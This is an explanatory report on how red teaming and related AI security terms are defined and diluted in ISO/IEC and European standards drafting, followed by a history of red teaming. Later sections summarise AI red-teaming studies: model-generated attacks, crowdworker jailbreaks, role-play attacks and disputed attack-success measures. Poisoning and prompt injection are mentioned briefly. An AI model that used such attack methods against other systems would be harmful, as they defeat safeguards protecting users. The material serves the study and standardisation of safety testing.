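# How research concepts like red teaming change meaning when written into formal standards

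## What consensus standards are and who writes them

Among AI researchers, red teaming means taking the part of an adversary and trying to make a model fail. Testers usually pick their own lines of attack, follow up whatever looks promising and change course when the model surprises them. An international committee is now turning this activity into a test process, in a project numbered ISO/IEC TS 42119-7. According to *ISO/IEC AWI TS 42119-7*, the project's page at the Serbian standards institute (ISS), the scope covers methods for planning and executing an assessment and procedures for documenting and reporting the findings. Researchers would count it as red teaming if someone got past a chatbot's safeguards in an afternoon and posted the transcript, but it would be hard to call that an assessment under the committee's scope without a plan, a record and a report.

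The committee's text will be a consensus standard, a document that a recognised standards body approves under rules requiring it to hear objections and resolve them as far as possible. The drafting rules in *Directives, Part 2* (ISO/IEC, 2021) define a standard as a document for common and repeated use that provides rules, guidelines or characteristics for activities or their results. A standard becomes binding only when a law or a contract refers to it, and the committee's wording can then determine what a company has to do.

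Government guidance differs from consensus standards, even when it comes from an agency with "standards" in its name. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal agency, asks the public to comment on its drafts but decides the final wording itself, without a vote by countries or companies. Its 2023 AI Risk Management Framework is voluntary guidance of this kind, as are the testing guides of the government AI safety institutes. Law, by contrast, comes from a legislature or regulator and binds people whether or not they agreed to the wording.

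### The committees and their members

Most international standards work on AI happens in ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42 (SC 42). ISO (the International Organization for Standardization) and IEC (the International Electrotechnical Commission) are federations of national standards bodies. JTC 1 is their joint committee for information technology, and SC 42 is its subcommittee for AI. SC 42 first met in April 2018. By July 2026 it had published 44 standards and had 48 more in development, according to Portail Qualité's *AI Act and Standardization* (2026), a data sheet from Luxembourg's standards authorities.

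The members of SC 42 are national bodies, such as ANSI for the United States, BSI for Britain and DIN for Germany. *SC 42 Business Plan 2025* (ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42, 2025) lists 49 participating members, which must vote and contribute, and 26 observing members, which may comment and attend meetings. Each country has one vote, whatever the size of its AI industry. Most national bodies decide their position in a domestic "mirror" committee. In Germany, a national group named Trustworthiness handles the red teaming specification, according to DIN's project page, *Artificial intelligence*. Luxembourg's mirror committee for all AI standards has 28 delegates.

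Working groups of individual experts draft the standards. SC 42 has more than 800 experts, and about 250 people attend each plenary meeting, half of them remotely. Most of the experts work for companies or consultancies; some are academics, and a few come from civil society. Under the procedural rules in the *Directives, Part 1* (ISO/IEC, 2026), experts from national delegations act in a personal capacity and not as representatives of the country that appointed them. Hosts may not charge a fee for meetings, but somebody still has to pay for travel and working time, which a large firm can do more easily than a university group or a charity.

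Organisations outside the national system can take part as liaisons. SC 42's category A liaisons, as listed by ISO, include Consumers International, the European Trade Union Confederation, the Partnership on AI and MLCommons, a consortium that builds AI benchmarks. Category A liaisons can appoint experts to working groups and propose new standards. Category C liaisons, such as the European Center for Not-for-Profit Law, take part only in working groups. Neither category can vote, so a civil society group can get text into a draft but needs the support of national bodies to keep it there.

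CEN and CENELEC, Europe's general and electrotechnical standards organisations, set up JTC 21 in June 2021 to write AI standards, including those that support the EU AI Act. Experts join the committee through their national bodies, as in SC 42. The European Commission starts the process for the AI Act standards with a formal request, which covers ten areas, including robustness, accuracy and cybersecurity. Commission officials attend JTC 21 meetings as observers and counsellors but do not draft. European standards written at the Commission's request are harmonised standards. The Commission reviews each one after publication. If it then cites the standard in the EU's Official Journal, a company that follows the standard gains a presumption of conformity with the legal requirements it covers.

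JTC 21 can adopt an international standard unchanged, and the Commission prefers to build on international work where it fits. In 2023, SC 42 published ISO/IEC 42001, a standard for managing AI within an organisation. The Commission found that the standard's goals and definitions did not match those of the quality management system in the AI Act, and asked for a new European standard. JTC 21 has since published one, EN 18286. A company can therefore encounter two standards on related subjects, from committees with overlapping membership, that use terms differently.

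ETSI, the European Telecommunications Standards Institute, is the third organisation that EU law recognises as a maker of European standards. Companies, universities and public agencies join it directly rather than through a national body. Its AI work centres on security.

### From proposal to publication

A standards document begins as a proposal, which has to state a scope and a justification and should come with a first draft or at least an outline. In April 2026, Singapore proposed ISO/IEC 42119-8, on testing generative AI, as SC 42 was about to meet there, according to Enterprise Singapore's *Singapore champions new global AI testing standardisation efforts* (2026). National bodies then consult in their own countries. For example, BSI's *ISO/IEC NP TS 42119-8* sets out the proposal's scope and purpose for British readers.

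Participating members normally have twelve weeks to vote on a proposal. It passes if two-thirds of those voting approve and, in a committee the size of SC 42, at least five of the approving members promise to provide experts for the work. Abstentions and "no" votes without a written reason do not count. Five countries out of 49 can therefore be enough to staff a project, as long as most of the others do not object.

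After approval, a working group writes and revises a working draft until its experts agree. ISO lists 42119-8 at this stage, as an approved project for which a working group has prepared a draft. ISO classifies it as a technical specification, although Singapore's announcement calls it an international standard. A technical specification can go from the working draft to a single eight-week ballot, while a full international standard must go through more stages.

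The text then enters the committee stage, where the secretariat sends it to all members as a committee draft and collects comments for eight to sixteen weeks. This is the main opportunity for countries to change the technical content, including definitions, and the committee has to respond to every comment. The committee may circulate several drafts. The chair can skip this stage unless doing so would put consensus or quality at risk.

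The chair decides when the members have reached consensus. ISO/IEC takes its formal definition of consensus from an older guide on standardisation terms. The definition requires general agreement, without "sustained opposition to substantial issues" from any important part of the interests concerned, and a process that tries to take all views into account and reconcile conflicting arguments. According to a note to the definition, consensus need not mean unanimity. Opposition counts as sustained only if people voice it at minuted meetings, an important part of the interests concerned maintains it, and it is incompatible with what the rest of the committee wants.

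The committee's leadership decides, case by case, who the concerned interests are and whether an objector counts as an important part of them. If so, the leadership must try in good faith to resolve the objection, but it does not have to succeed. ISO/IEC states that sustained opposition is not a veto. Objectors can appeal. If the chair is in doubt about a revised committee draft, a two-thirds vote of the participating members can settle the matter. A lone academic who thinks a definition has lost its technical meaning therefore has a right to be heard and to have the objection recorded in the minutes, but can stop the text only with allies whom the leadership considers important.

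At the enquiry stage the counting becomes strict. All national bodies, including those that never joined SC 42, have twelve weeks to vote on the enquiry draft, and the draft has to pass two tests:

- at least two-thirds of the votes from participating members are in favour;
- no more than one-quarter of all votes are negative.

Neither count includes abstentions or negative votes without technical comments. Suppose 40 participating members vote, 28 for and 12 against, and ten other countries also vote. The draft passes the first test with 70%. If all ten other countries vote in favour, 12 of the 50 votes are negative, or 24%, and the draft is approved. If one of the ten votes against, the negative share rises to 26% and the draft fails. A minority of just over a quarter can therefore block a standard at this stage, which it could not do by argument alone at the committee stage.

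An approved draft that needs no technical changes goes straight to publication. If the committee makes technical changes, it usually circulates a final draft for a six-week vote under the same two tests. Nobody may change the technical content after that, and the committee holds late comments for the next revision. ISO/IEC cancels a project that has not reached this final stage within 36 months, unless the committee obtains its one extension of up to a year. CEN and CENELEC follow a similar sequence of drafting, enquiry and voting, but have their own voting rules.

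### What each kind of document can require

These committees publish several kinds of document that differ a good deal in what they can require of a reader, though people often call them all "standards".

| Document | What it can contain | Vote needed to publish | Example on AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical report | Information only | Simple majority of participating members voting | ISO/IEC TR 20226:2025, environmental sustainability |
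| Technical specification | Requirements, on a subject still in development or without enough support for a full standard | Two-thirds of participating members voting | ISO/IEC TS 42119-2:2025, overview of testing AI systems |
| International standard | Requirements and recommendations | Two-thirds of participating members voting, and no more than a quarter of all votes negative | ISO/IEC 42001:2023, AI management system |
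| European standard | Requirements and recommendations, in some cases written to match EU law | Vote of the European national bodies | EN 18286:2026, quality management for the AI Act |

A technical report can describe red teaming but cannot recommend or require it, whereas a technical specification can require it. Competing technical specifications on the same subject are allowed as long as none conflicts with an existing international standard, so two of them could give the same term different meanings. Countries can choose whether to adopt an international standard, but CEN and CENELEC members must adopt a European standard as a national standard and withdraw any national standard that conflicts with it.

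Standards writers separate normative parts, which set out what a user must do to claim conformity, from informative parts, which only explain. In the normative parts, they use a small set of verbs with fixed meanings to show how binding each statement is. "Shall" marks a requirement, an objectively checkable criterion that a company has to meet to claim conformity. "Should" marks a recommendation, a course the committee thinks particularly suitable without ruling out others. "May" gives permission, and "can" states only that something is possible. ISO/IEC keeps "must" for constraints from outside the document, such as a law of nature.

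Suppose a standard contained the sentence "The tester shall attempt attacks that combine several prompts." A company that tries only single prompts would not conform. If "should" replaced "shall", the same company would conform, though an auditor may ask why it ignored the advice. With "can", the sentence would only state a possibility and require nothing. The document's definition of red teaming could be identical in all three versions. Miesner and Mattiuzzo (2015), writing for KAN, a German body that works on occupational safety in standards, urge committees to decide clearly whether a requirement is necessary, and suggest that an unnecessary one may be better left out.

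### Paid access

Anyone can download NIST's guidance for free, but ISO sells most of its standards. ISO (2025) charges 159 Swiss francs for ISO/IEC TS 42119-2, a 34-page overview of testing AI systems. It applies an older series on software testing to AI, so a reader who wants to follow it in full may have to buy parts of that series too. Drafts are harder to get. SC 42 keeps its working documents behind a login, although some national bodies, including BSI, let the public read and comment on a draft at the enquiry stage.

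Titles, scopes and abstracts are free, and ISO puts the definitions from its standards in an open online database. A researcher can therefore often look up how a standard defines robustness but not read its requirements. Some universities subscribe to the full texts, but many of the people best placed to notice that a term has changed meaning will see only the definition. Outside criticism of AI standards has the same weakness when it relies on scopes, old drafts and second-hand accounts.

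### Four ways a term can change

A term can change in four ways when it moves from research into a standard, and one text may combine several of them. *Narrowing* means that the term comes to cover fewer activities or failures, as "red teaming" would if a committee confined it to attacks on a system's security and left out harmful answers to ordinary users. *Broadening* means that the term comes to cover more, as "red teaming" would if it also included running a fixed list of prompts through a model.

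In a *shift from result to process*, a word that described how a system performs comes to describe what an organisation does. Researchers call a model robust if it keeps giving correct answers when its inputs change, but a standard might instead require the developer to have a procedure for assessing robustness and to keep records of it. In a *loss of threshold*, the standard keeps the test but drops the result needed to pass. A developer could then measure how often attacks succeed, record 40%, and conform just as well as one that recorded 2%.

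Any of these changes can dilute a term, so that less work or a weaker result satisfies it, but none necessarily does. A company may have to do more to meet a narrower definition with a demanding threshold than a broad one with no threshold.

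## How the rules for writing a definition change what it says

Some of these changes happen without anyone on the committee wanting them, because ISO and IEC limit what a definition may contain. If a researcher's proposed definition of red teaming includes a number of hours or a pass mark, other members will probably remove it, even if they have no view on red teaming. The limits come from the ISO/IEC Directives, Part 2, which also defines "shall" and "may", and from ISO 704 (ISO, 2000), a standard on how to write terminology in any field.

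### What a definition may contain

The Directives require that a definition be able to replace its term in a sentence. Under ISO 704, a definition is valid if this substitution does not change the meaning. A definition is therefore written as a phrase that does not start with "a" or "the".

ISO 704, which illustrates many of its rules with pencils, defines a lead pencil as a pencil with graphite set inside wood that the user sharpens away. The definition starts with a broader concept (pencil) and adds only what distinguishes this kind from others. The fact that a lead pencil must be sharpened before someone can write with it goes into a note, because it isn't needed to tell lead pencils from other pencils. The choice of distinguishing features determines what the term covers. A definition of a mechanical pencil that requires a push button excludes pencils that advance the lead in some other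 way, while one that doesn't specify the type of refill includes ballpoint pens.

The Directives also forbid requirements in definitions. If a committee wants every red team to include an outsider, it has to say so in a later clause using "shall", where national bodies can see that they are voting on a requirement and an auditor can find it.

Committees should look for an existing definition before they write a new one, so that a word does not mean something different in every standard. ISO 704 lets a committee adopt an existing definition unchanged only if it fits the other concepts in the new document; otherwise, the committee must adapt it. But any change to an essential characteristic produces a different concept under the old name.

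European committees face a further difficulty because some of their key terms come from a statute. According to ISO 704, legal definitions tend to set out how to interpret a word in one particular law. A regulation might define "organization" as a body not operating for profit, although companies are organisations too. A standard should define the concept itself and explain any restriction in the body of the text. But a standard that supports the AI Act can hardly depart from the Act's definition of an AI system. ISO 704's rules are long-standing, and the current edition (ISO, 2022) still has subclauses on the substitution principle, deficient definitions and notes.

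### The rules at work in a European draft

JTC 21's draft standard on AI cybersecurity, prEN 18282, went to DIN and the other European national bodies for enquiry in May 2026. The committee wrote it to support Article 15(5) of the AI Act, which covers the cybersecurity of high-risk systems. Some of its definitions come from EU law and others from international standards, and source notes under them record the committee's changes.

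The Act defines an AI system as one that "may exhibit adaptiveness after deployment". In a standard, "may" gives permission, so the committee replaced it with "can", citing the use of verbs in standards in its source note. But "can" is also ambiguous, because a system that "can exhibit adaptiveness" sounds like one that is able to keep learning after release, which would exclude a model with fixed weights. The committee therefore added a note explaining that "can" marks a possibility and that not all AI systems have this ability. The note preserves the legal meaning, but anyone who copies the definition without it may lose that meaning.

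A definition can also change while its words stay the same. In prEN 18282, "risk" combines the probability of harm with its severity, as it does in the Act. The committee dropped only an initial "the", to comply with the drafting rules. But "probability" now links to another entry, where it is a synonym of "likelihood" and means the "chance of something happening". That entry comes from ISO 31000, a general standard on risk management, and a note under it allows the chance to be judged subjectively or described only in general terms. A provider can therefore meet the definition by rating the probability of harm as "low". The Act does not require a number either, so the committee may have changed nothing. Still, it chose the looser reading and put it in a separate entry, which a lawyer looking up "risk" could easily miss.

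"Cybersecurity risk for AI systems" has a separate entry, adapted from the Cyber Resilience Act, the EU's law on the security of digital products. It concerns the potential for loss or disruption from an incident, and a note based on ISO/IEC 27000, the vocabulary of information security, refers to harm to an organisation. A recruitment system that rejects applicants unfairly, while working as built and with nobody attacking it, poses a risk but probably not a cybersecurity risk. The theft of its model would be a cybersecurity risk even if no applicant suffered.

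The draft also changes "cybersecurity for AI systems" from a result (how well a system holds up) to a process (something people do). The source for the term is recital 76 of the AI Act, which describes cybersecurity as crucial to making AI systems resilient against malicious third parties. A recital explains a law and does not define terms, so the committee had to supply a definition, and it chose the "activities necessary to ensure" this resilience. The source note does not mention any modification. The EU's Cybersecurity Act of 2019 had already defined cybersecurity as activities.

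The committee's definition of "adversarial example" is both narrower and broader than the Act's description. The draft's scope follows the Act, which describes adversarial examples as inputs designed to cause a model to make a mistake. The definition covers inputs that contain "a small perturbation compared to a typical or expected input" and make the system behave in a very different and unwanted way. Applied to the scope, this definition excludes large changes, such as a bright sticker over half a road sign, but includes accidents, since a speck of dust on a camera lens may also be a small perturbation. The attacker's intention appears only below the definition, in an example about misleading image recognition systems with artificial noise and a note about attacks that rely on carefully crafting or selecting such inputs.

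The rules encourage committees to reuse approved definitions, but a reused definition can also belong to a different concept with the same name. prEN 18282 takes "inference" from ISO/IEC 22989, SC 42's vocabulary of AI terms, where it means "reasoning by which conclusions are derived from known premises". Elsewhere the draft uses the word as engineers do, for running a trained model on new data, and links those uses to the same entry. It also links to that entry from "membership inference", an attack that works out whether a particular record was in the training data. Neither use passes the substitution test. "Detect" fails it too. The draft defines this verb as a kind of "measure", so substituting the definition into "measures to detect attacks" gives "measures to measure".

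A committee that borrows definitions from another committee's draft also depends on that committee's timetable. JTC 21 took "data poisoning attack" and "model theft" from a draft of ISO/IEC 27090 and edited both. In the international draft, the attacker manipulates training data "to affect" the system's behaviour. JTC 21 changed this to "affecting", so poisoning that has no effect no longer seems to count, although the European draft defines every attack as an attempt. The source note includes the new wording but no reason for it. The final text of 27090, ISO/IEC's *Cybersecurity — Artificial intelligence (AI) — Addressing security threats and compromises to AI systems* (2026), came out on 14 October 2026, five months after the European draft. JTC 21 now has to check whether the final text still contains the definitions it borrowed.

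Source notes are the best public record of such edits, but their detail is uneven. In ISO/IEC's overview of AI testing, TS 42119-2 (*Artificial intelligence — Testing of AI — Part 2*, 2025), a note records that the committee removed one comma from the definition of "stakeholder". The committee made a much larger change to the definition of "risk", replacing "harm" with "a negative event", but the note reads only "Definition revised". ISO/IEC also sells a redline of the draft, which marks the changes between April and May 2025. In the first five definitions, the editors changed the numbering, the order of two names and the wording of a note about another comma, but none of these edits affected meaning. Substantive changes probably happened earlier, in the working drafts that SC 42 keeps behind a login.

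As a result, two current documents from overlapping communities define basic terms differently. ISO/IEC TS 42119-2 defines an AI system as one that generates outputs for "human-defined objectives". In prEN 18282, as in the Act, the objectives can be implicit, and the system has to infer how to generate its outputs. ISO/IEC TS 42119-2 defines an AI model as a "machine-readable representation of knowledge", while prEN 18282 defines it as a computational model that generates outputs.

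### A definition of red teaming, step by step

The following example is an illustration, and both the paragraph and the definition are invented. Suppose a researcher describes red teaming like this:

> In red teaming, people who did not build a chatbot spend at least 40 hours trying to make it explain how to build a weapon. They can use any method open to a determined attacker, and they should change tactics as they learn. The chatbot fails if any one prompt gets usable instructions in three out of ten attempts.

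The paragraph describes an attacker, a target, a level of effort and a success criterion. To turn it into a definition, a drafter needs a broader concept to build on, and can take one from an existing definition. ISO/IEC TS 42119-2 defines testing as a "set of activities conducted to facilitate discovery or evaluation of properties" of whatever the tester is examining. Red teaming is then defined as "testing in which" some further condition is met.

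The drafter next replaces "chatbot" with "AI system" because chatbots are only one kind of AI system, and naming them would make the definition too narrow. Naming weapon instructions would also make it too narrow, since they are only one kind of bad output. Instead, the drafter can use behaviour "contrary to its intended use", a phrase from the definitions of prompt injection (smuggling instructions into a model's input) in prEN 18282.

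The attacker is harder to define. ISO/IEC 27000 defines "attack" as an attempt to damage, expose, steal or gain unauthorised access to an asset, or to use it without authority. The drafter could reuse that definition, as prEN 18282 does. But someone who asks a public chatbot an ordinary question and gets a dangerous answer has stolen nothing and was allowed to ask. The definition could therefore narrow red teaming to security testing without anyone having proposed it. A drafter who notices the problem might write "testers act as adversaries" instead.

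The researcher also wanted testers who did not build the chatbot. But developers can also act as adversaries, so the drafter treats independence as common but not essential and moves it to a note. The advice to change tactics is a recommendation, so it also becomes a note, with "can" in place of "should". The drafter cuts the phrase about any method open to a determined attacker, thinking that "adversaries" covers it.

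That leaves the numbers. If the 40 hours stayed in the definition, 39 hours of the same work would not be red teaming. The hours are really a requirement on the tester, and the three-in-ten rule is a requirement on the chatbot. Neither may stay, and a note would be an odd place for them, since ISO 704 reserves notes for secondary information. The drafter deletes both. The entry now reads:

> red teaming
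>
> testing in which testers act as adversaries to find ways of making an AI system behave contrary to its intended use
>
> EXAMPLE Trying to make a chatbot explain how to build a weapon.
>
> Note 1 to entry: Testers can be people who did not develop the AI system.
>
> Note 2 to entry: Testers can change their methods in response to the AI system's behaviour.

The definition passes the substitution test, because it can replace the term in "The provider shall carry out red teaming before release" without changing what the sentence means. But under this definition, an engineer who spends an hour attacking a chatbot she built herself is red teaming, whatever she finds. The term now covers more activities and no longer sets a minimum for what counts, even though the drafter followed the rules and did not intend to weaken it.

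The committee can restore the numbers as requirements in a later clause, and prEN 18282 has separate clauses on red-team testing and acceptance criteria. But the committee must then agree on each number separately, and a law or contract that uses only the definition will not include those clauses.

ISO 704 requires a committee to identify the essential characteristics of a concept, but it does not specify what those are for red teaming. A different drafter might have decided that changing tactics is what separates red teaming from other adversarial testing, and put it in the definition. Running a fixed list of prompts would then not count as red teaming, though it does under the entry above. Researchers who want to influence a definition would do better to argue about which characteristics are essential than to defend their numbers.

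### What sociologists would expect

Sociologists have long studied how groups with different aims share words and records. *Institutional Ecology, 'Translations' and Boundary Objects*, by Susan Leigh Star and James Griesemer (1989), describes a natural history museum in Berkeley in the early twentieth century. Professional zoologists, amateur collectors, trappers and university administrators built it together without agreeing on what the work was for. They could do so partly because they shared what Star and Griesemer called boundary objects, such as specimens and maps, which each group used in its own way but all recognised as the same thing.

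Red teaming as a loose term fits this account well. A security engineer, a researcher who studies harmful answers and a regulator can all call for more of it while each has different work in mind. The account fits less well inside a committee, where a shared loose word gets in the way. The *Best Practices Guide for IT Vocabulary* (2015), from SC 42's parent committee, ISO/IEC JTC 1, reports that members "frequently argue over the term", each believing that their own understanding is the only one, when they ought to explain which concept they mean. Translation can also cause trouble, as when one committee had to give up the English term "moniker" because some countries' translations of it were unacceptable.

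The substitution test also works against the looseness that makes a boundary object useful. Star and Griesemer allowed for something like this, since in their account the museum's director used standardised methods as well as boundary objects to coordinate his collectors. Some looseness also remains after drafting. The definition of "testing" in ISO/IEC TS 42119-2 covers almost anything a tester might do, which may be why people from different fields could agree on it.

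In *Sorting Things Out*, Bowker and Star (1999) studied classifications such as the international list of diseases and the racial categories of apartheid South Africa. They argued that every category makes some things visible and hides others, and that people stop noticing the choice once forms and records depend on it. ISO/IEC JTC 1 gives the example of Pluto, which stopped being a planet when astronomers revised the definition in 2006, although Pluto itself had not changed.

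In ISO/IEC TS 42119-2, the committee classes exploratory testing, in which testers devise their tests as they go, as a "test practice" rather than a "test design technique" because it does not in itself provide a way to create test cases. The document pairs techniques, rather than practices, with measures of coverage, which show how thoroughly someone has tested. Red teaming as researchers practise it looks a lot like exploratory testing. If committees class it the same way, it may have no measure of thoroughness of its own, and an auditor may find a fixed list of prompts easier to assess. Bowker and Star would expect this. They would also notice that the European definition of cybersecurity refers to "malicious third parties", which leaves out a user who gets a harmful answer by accident.

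Bowker and Star's account is less useful for understanding the change from "may" to "can", because no point of view won and the committee recorded the edit openly. Their most powerful cases also concern people who lived under a classification for years, and nobody has yet lived under this one.

In *A World of Standards but not a Standard World*, Stefan Timmermans and Steven Epstein (2010) reviewed research on many kinds of standards. They treated standardisation as continuing work to make things uniform across times and places, and found that a standard often lasts better if it leaves its users some freedom. They also separated standards that fix terms from those that fix procedures or levels of performance. This distinction explains how a committee can accept a very broad definition. ISO/IEC TS 42119-2 defines testing broadly but uses "shall" to require testers to follow the processes in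 another standard. prEN 18282 allows flexibility elsewhere, letting a provider use another measure when a technique is not reasonably attainable, if it justifies this in its documentation.

Timmermans and Epstein stress negotiation, which fits the choice of essential characteristics but not the mistake over "inference", since probably nobody negotiated that. The drafters seem to have followed the rule on reuse without trying the definition in a sentence. Timmermans and Epstein's review also discusses at length how people use a standard once they have it, but JTC 21 does not plan to publish this one before January 2027.

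## What red teaming meant before it was standardised

Red teaming already had several meanings before SC 42 or JTC 21 took it up, so the committees could narrow or dilute it. People in defence were disagreeing about the term long before anyone applied it to chatbots.

### From war games to a habit of thought

The "red" in red teaming comes from war games. According to *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta, 2025), Prussian officers in the early nineteenth century played Kriegsspiel, a tabletop war game with blue pieces for their own side and red for the enemy. During the Cold War, the RAND Corporation ran simulations for the US government in which the red team stood for the Soviet Union. This kind of red team imitates a particular opponent, so it fails if it behaves as its own side would.

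By 2003 the US military was using the term much more loosely. That year the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, described three kinds of red team in *The Role and Status of DoD Red Teaming Activities*: stand-ins for an adversary, devil's advocates, and outsiders who offer independent judgment. The stand-ins already included teams that attacked computer systems. Other red teams hardly imitated anyone. A Navy programme that began in the early 1970s looked for physically possible ways to threaten American missile submarines, whether or not the Soviet Union was likely to try them. In 1998 a committee under Donald Rumsfeld re-examined the intelligence agencies' data on ballistic missiles and reached different conclusions about the threat. The Board thought that in all these activities an organisation sets up the team to challenge its own plans and assumptions.

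Much of the Board's advice concerned the team's place in the organisation. The team had to be independent enough to criticise a programme, but close enough to the programme and to a senior official that someone would act on its findings. Teams failed when they lost their independence to the bureaucracy or became outside critics with little influence.

The UK Ministry of Defence's *Red Teaming Handbook* (2021) moves further from the war game. It defines red teaming as the independent use of "structured, creative and critical thinking techniques" to help someone make a better decision or product. A team that adopts an adversary's point of view is instead called a "red cell", and the ministry warns that people often confuse the two. In British terms, most AI researchers would therefore be running red cells. The same edition also puts less emphasis on having a separate team, because forming one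 takes time and money, and encourages individuals to adopt a "red team mindset" in their daily work. This broadened the term, in the sense used above, without the involvement of a standards committee. The definition was still current in April 2026, when Wired-Gov's *Red Teaming Handbook* (2026), a notice about the publication, repeated it.

### Attackers with permission

In computer security, a red team attacks an organisation with its consent. Majumdar and colleagues trace the practice to the 1980s, when the US National Security Agency had independent evaluators play the attacker against classified systems. The team usually has a goal, such as reaching a particular set of files, and part of the test is how well the defenders notice and respond. Before the attack starts, the team and the organisation agree on rules of engagement, which set out the scope, the kind of attacker to imitate, the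 limits and the legal protections. *From Firewalls to Frontiers* (Sinha, Grimes and colleagues, 2025) treats imitating a realistic adversary as the defining feature of all red teaming.

Penetration testing is narrower than red teaming. Suppose a hospital wants to know whether its patient website is secure. Penetration testers would look for flaws in the website and list them. A red team with the goal of reaching patient records might ignore the website and talk the help desk into resetting a doctor's password. It would report one route in, and perhaps that nobody noticed the intrusion, but it might miss a dozen flaws that the penetration testers would have found.

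Even in cybersecurity, the meaning of "red teaming" was still disputed when AI researchers borrowed the term. The Cyber Scheme's *Red Team Definition*, written with an industry working group, attributes confusion in the market to the lack of standard definitions and to a belief that red teaming is simply "better" than penetration testing. As a result, some clients ask for something they don't need.

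### Two studies from 2022

Perez, Huang and colleagues at DeepMind replaced the human attacker with a language model in *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models* (2022). They prompted Gopher, a model with 280 billion parameters, to continue a list of questions to ask someone. They then put half a million of these questions to a chatbot built on the same model, and a smaller model judged whether each reply was offensive. It flagged 18,444 replies (3.7%), which the researchers counted as failures of the chatbot.

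This first experiment was barely adversarial. The prompt asked for ordinary questions, and only about 2% of those generated were offensive, compared with 36% in an earlier set written by paid human attackers. The researchers then trained the attacking model to favour questions that drew offensive replies. One version succeeded more than 40% of the time, but 78% of its questions contained the word "invisible", as in asking what the chatbot would do if it were invisible. The success rate rose, but the search narrowed because the model repeatedly exploited one weakness. The method has no set stopping point, since only computing power and the variety of the questions limit the number of tests. Perez and colleagues offered it as a complement to manual testing and did not expect it to find every failure.

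A few months later, Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues (2022) described an exercise with human attackers in *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms*. Their employer, the AI company Anthropic, paid 324 crowdworkers in the United States to talk to its models and make them "behave badly". The workers made 38,961 attacks, most of them one to four turns long. At each turn they saw two replies and chose the more harmful one, and at the end they rated their success from 0 to 4. The researchers let the workers decide what counted as "harmful" because they considered the term too complex and subjective to define.

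They also scored each reply for harmlessness with a model they had trained on the workers' choices, and used the lowest score in a conversation to rate the whole attack. Larger assistants trained with human feedback were harder to attack according to the model's scores, but the workers' own ratings showed no clear effect of size.

Three reviewers rated each of 1,000 attacks again, but they agreed only weakly with one another and with the original attacker, scoring 0.32 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. Reducing the ratings to success or failure raised the score to 0.49. Coverage was also uneven. About 50 workers produced some 80% of the attacks, and a few padded their output by asking for insults beginning with a particular letter, then repeating the request with other letters. Anthropic's own staff, testing informally, found a type of attack that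 was missing from the data, in which the user asks the model to play a malevolent character.

Ganguli and colleagues ended their paper with open questions for the field, including who should red team and what counts as a successful attempt, and called for shared norms and technical standards. Part of the demand for a standard therefore came from researchers who had red teamed on a large scale and still could not define a successful attempt exactly.

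Researchers still have not agreed on what counts as a successful attack. Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues (2026), in *What Counts as Attack Success?*, reviewed 76 papers on red teaming language models. Only five developed their own definition of harm, and 23 gave none. The reviewers then ran eight automated judges from this literature on the same set of replies from Meta's Llama 2 and Llama 3. Under one type of attack, a human annotator found success rates of 4.2% for Llama 2 and 5.0% for Llama 3, while the judges' figures ranged from 1.9% to 7.7%. One judge rated Llama 3 about twice as vulnerable as Llama 2. Another rated Llama 2 more vulnerable, though that difference could be due to chance. Some of the disagreement came from errors, such as one judge flagging refusals because they mentioned bombs. Only one person labelled the replies, so the human figures are only a reference point.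 But if a standard required an attack success rate without specifying how to judge success, a company could pick the judge that gave it the lowest rate.

### Four activities with one name

In August 2023, thousands of people signed up to test eight language models at DEF CON, a hacker conference in Las Vegas. They tried, for instance, to get the models to insist on a wrong answer to a maths problem or reveal a made-up credit card number. The event made provoking bad replies the form of AI red teaming best known to the public. CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, reported at the time that some experts thought this was closer to stress-testing software than to red teaming in the security sense. By then, "red teaming" referred to at least four activities.

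| Activity | Target | Adversary | When it stops | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attacking security | An organisation's computers, staff and premises, including any AI it uses | A realistic intruder | The team reaches its goal or the agreed period ends | An account of how the team got in, for the defenders to act on |
| Provoking harmful output | A model or chatbot, mostly through prompts | A malicious user, or an ordinary one who is unlucky | Time, pay or computing power runs out | Examples of bad replies, often with a success rate and data for retraining |
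| Probing for dangerous abilities | A model, sometimes without its safeguards | Someone who wants help with a weapon, for example, or nobody in particular | Experts think they have seen enough, or the release date arrives | A judgment of what the model could help someone do, often unpublished |
| Questioning the whole organisation | Plans and assumptions, including whether to build the system at all | A rival, a devil's advocate or nobody | Someone has to make the decision | Advice to the people who decide |

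Outside computer security, few red teams publish a rule for when to stop. Most seem to stop when they run out of money or time, which makes the result hard to interpret when they find nothing.

The third activity is the hardest to separate from related ones. At a workshop that CSET (2025) held with researchers, officials and companies, the line between red teaming and capability elicitation (trying to make a model show its full ability) was particularly unclear, and people often use the terms interchangeably. But the results mean different things. A chemist who gets dangerous instructions from a model without safeguards has learned what it can do, and if she gets them from the public version, she has also defeated its safeguards. CSET suggested that tests of safeguards might always include a version without them for comparison.

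Workshop participants generally thought that red teaming needs an adversary, but they did not settle the question. Some red teamers and researchers hold that the term now covers safety tests in which nobody plays one. Practitioners are similarly divided. In interviews for *Organization Matters* (2025), staff at firms that test other companies' models described simulating an attacker to find technical risks, while a risk manager described checking in advance that a model would not produce harmful content.

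A benchmark gives every model the same questions so that people can compare the scores, whereas a red teamer can change the next question in response to the last answer. Anthropic called red teaming "dynamic, adaptable, and oftentimes interactive" in a memo on the 2022 study. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) point out in *Comparison requires valid measurement* that automated attacks blur this distinction, and they consider the current use of "red teaming" overly broad. Reusing Perez and colleagues' half a million questions on another model, for example, would make them a benchmark. The dataset that Wan and colleagues found most often in red teaming papers is a fixed list of 520 harmful requests, although researchers vary the attacks they build on it.

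An auditor compares something with criteria set beforehand and reports whether it meets them, whereas a red team can find a failure that no criterion anticipated. A red team can prove that a weakness exists, but not that there are no others. Security researchers have also warned that treating red teaming as an audit makes people share less about possible vulnerabilities, presumably because someone who expects a pass or a fail has a reason to keep quiet about weak spots. A standard that auditors rely on will have to deal with this reluctance to share.

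### How far the exercises differed

The fullest comparison is *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (2024), by Feffer, Sinha and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University. After a 2023 US executive order made red teaming part of federal AI policy, they examined six exercises with public reports, including the two 2022 studies and the DEF CON event. They also classified 104 research papers and read the comments that companies and others had sent to NIST about red teaming.

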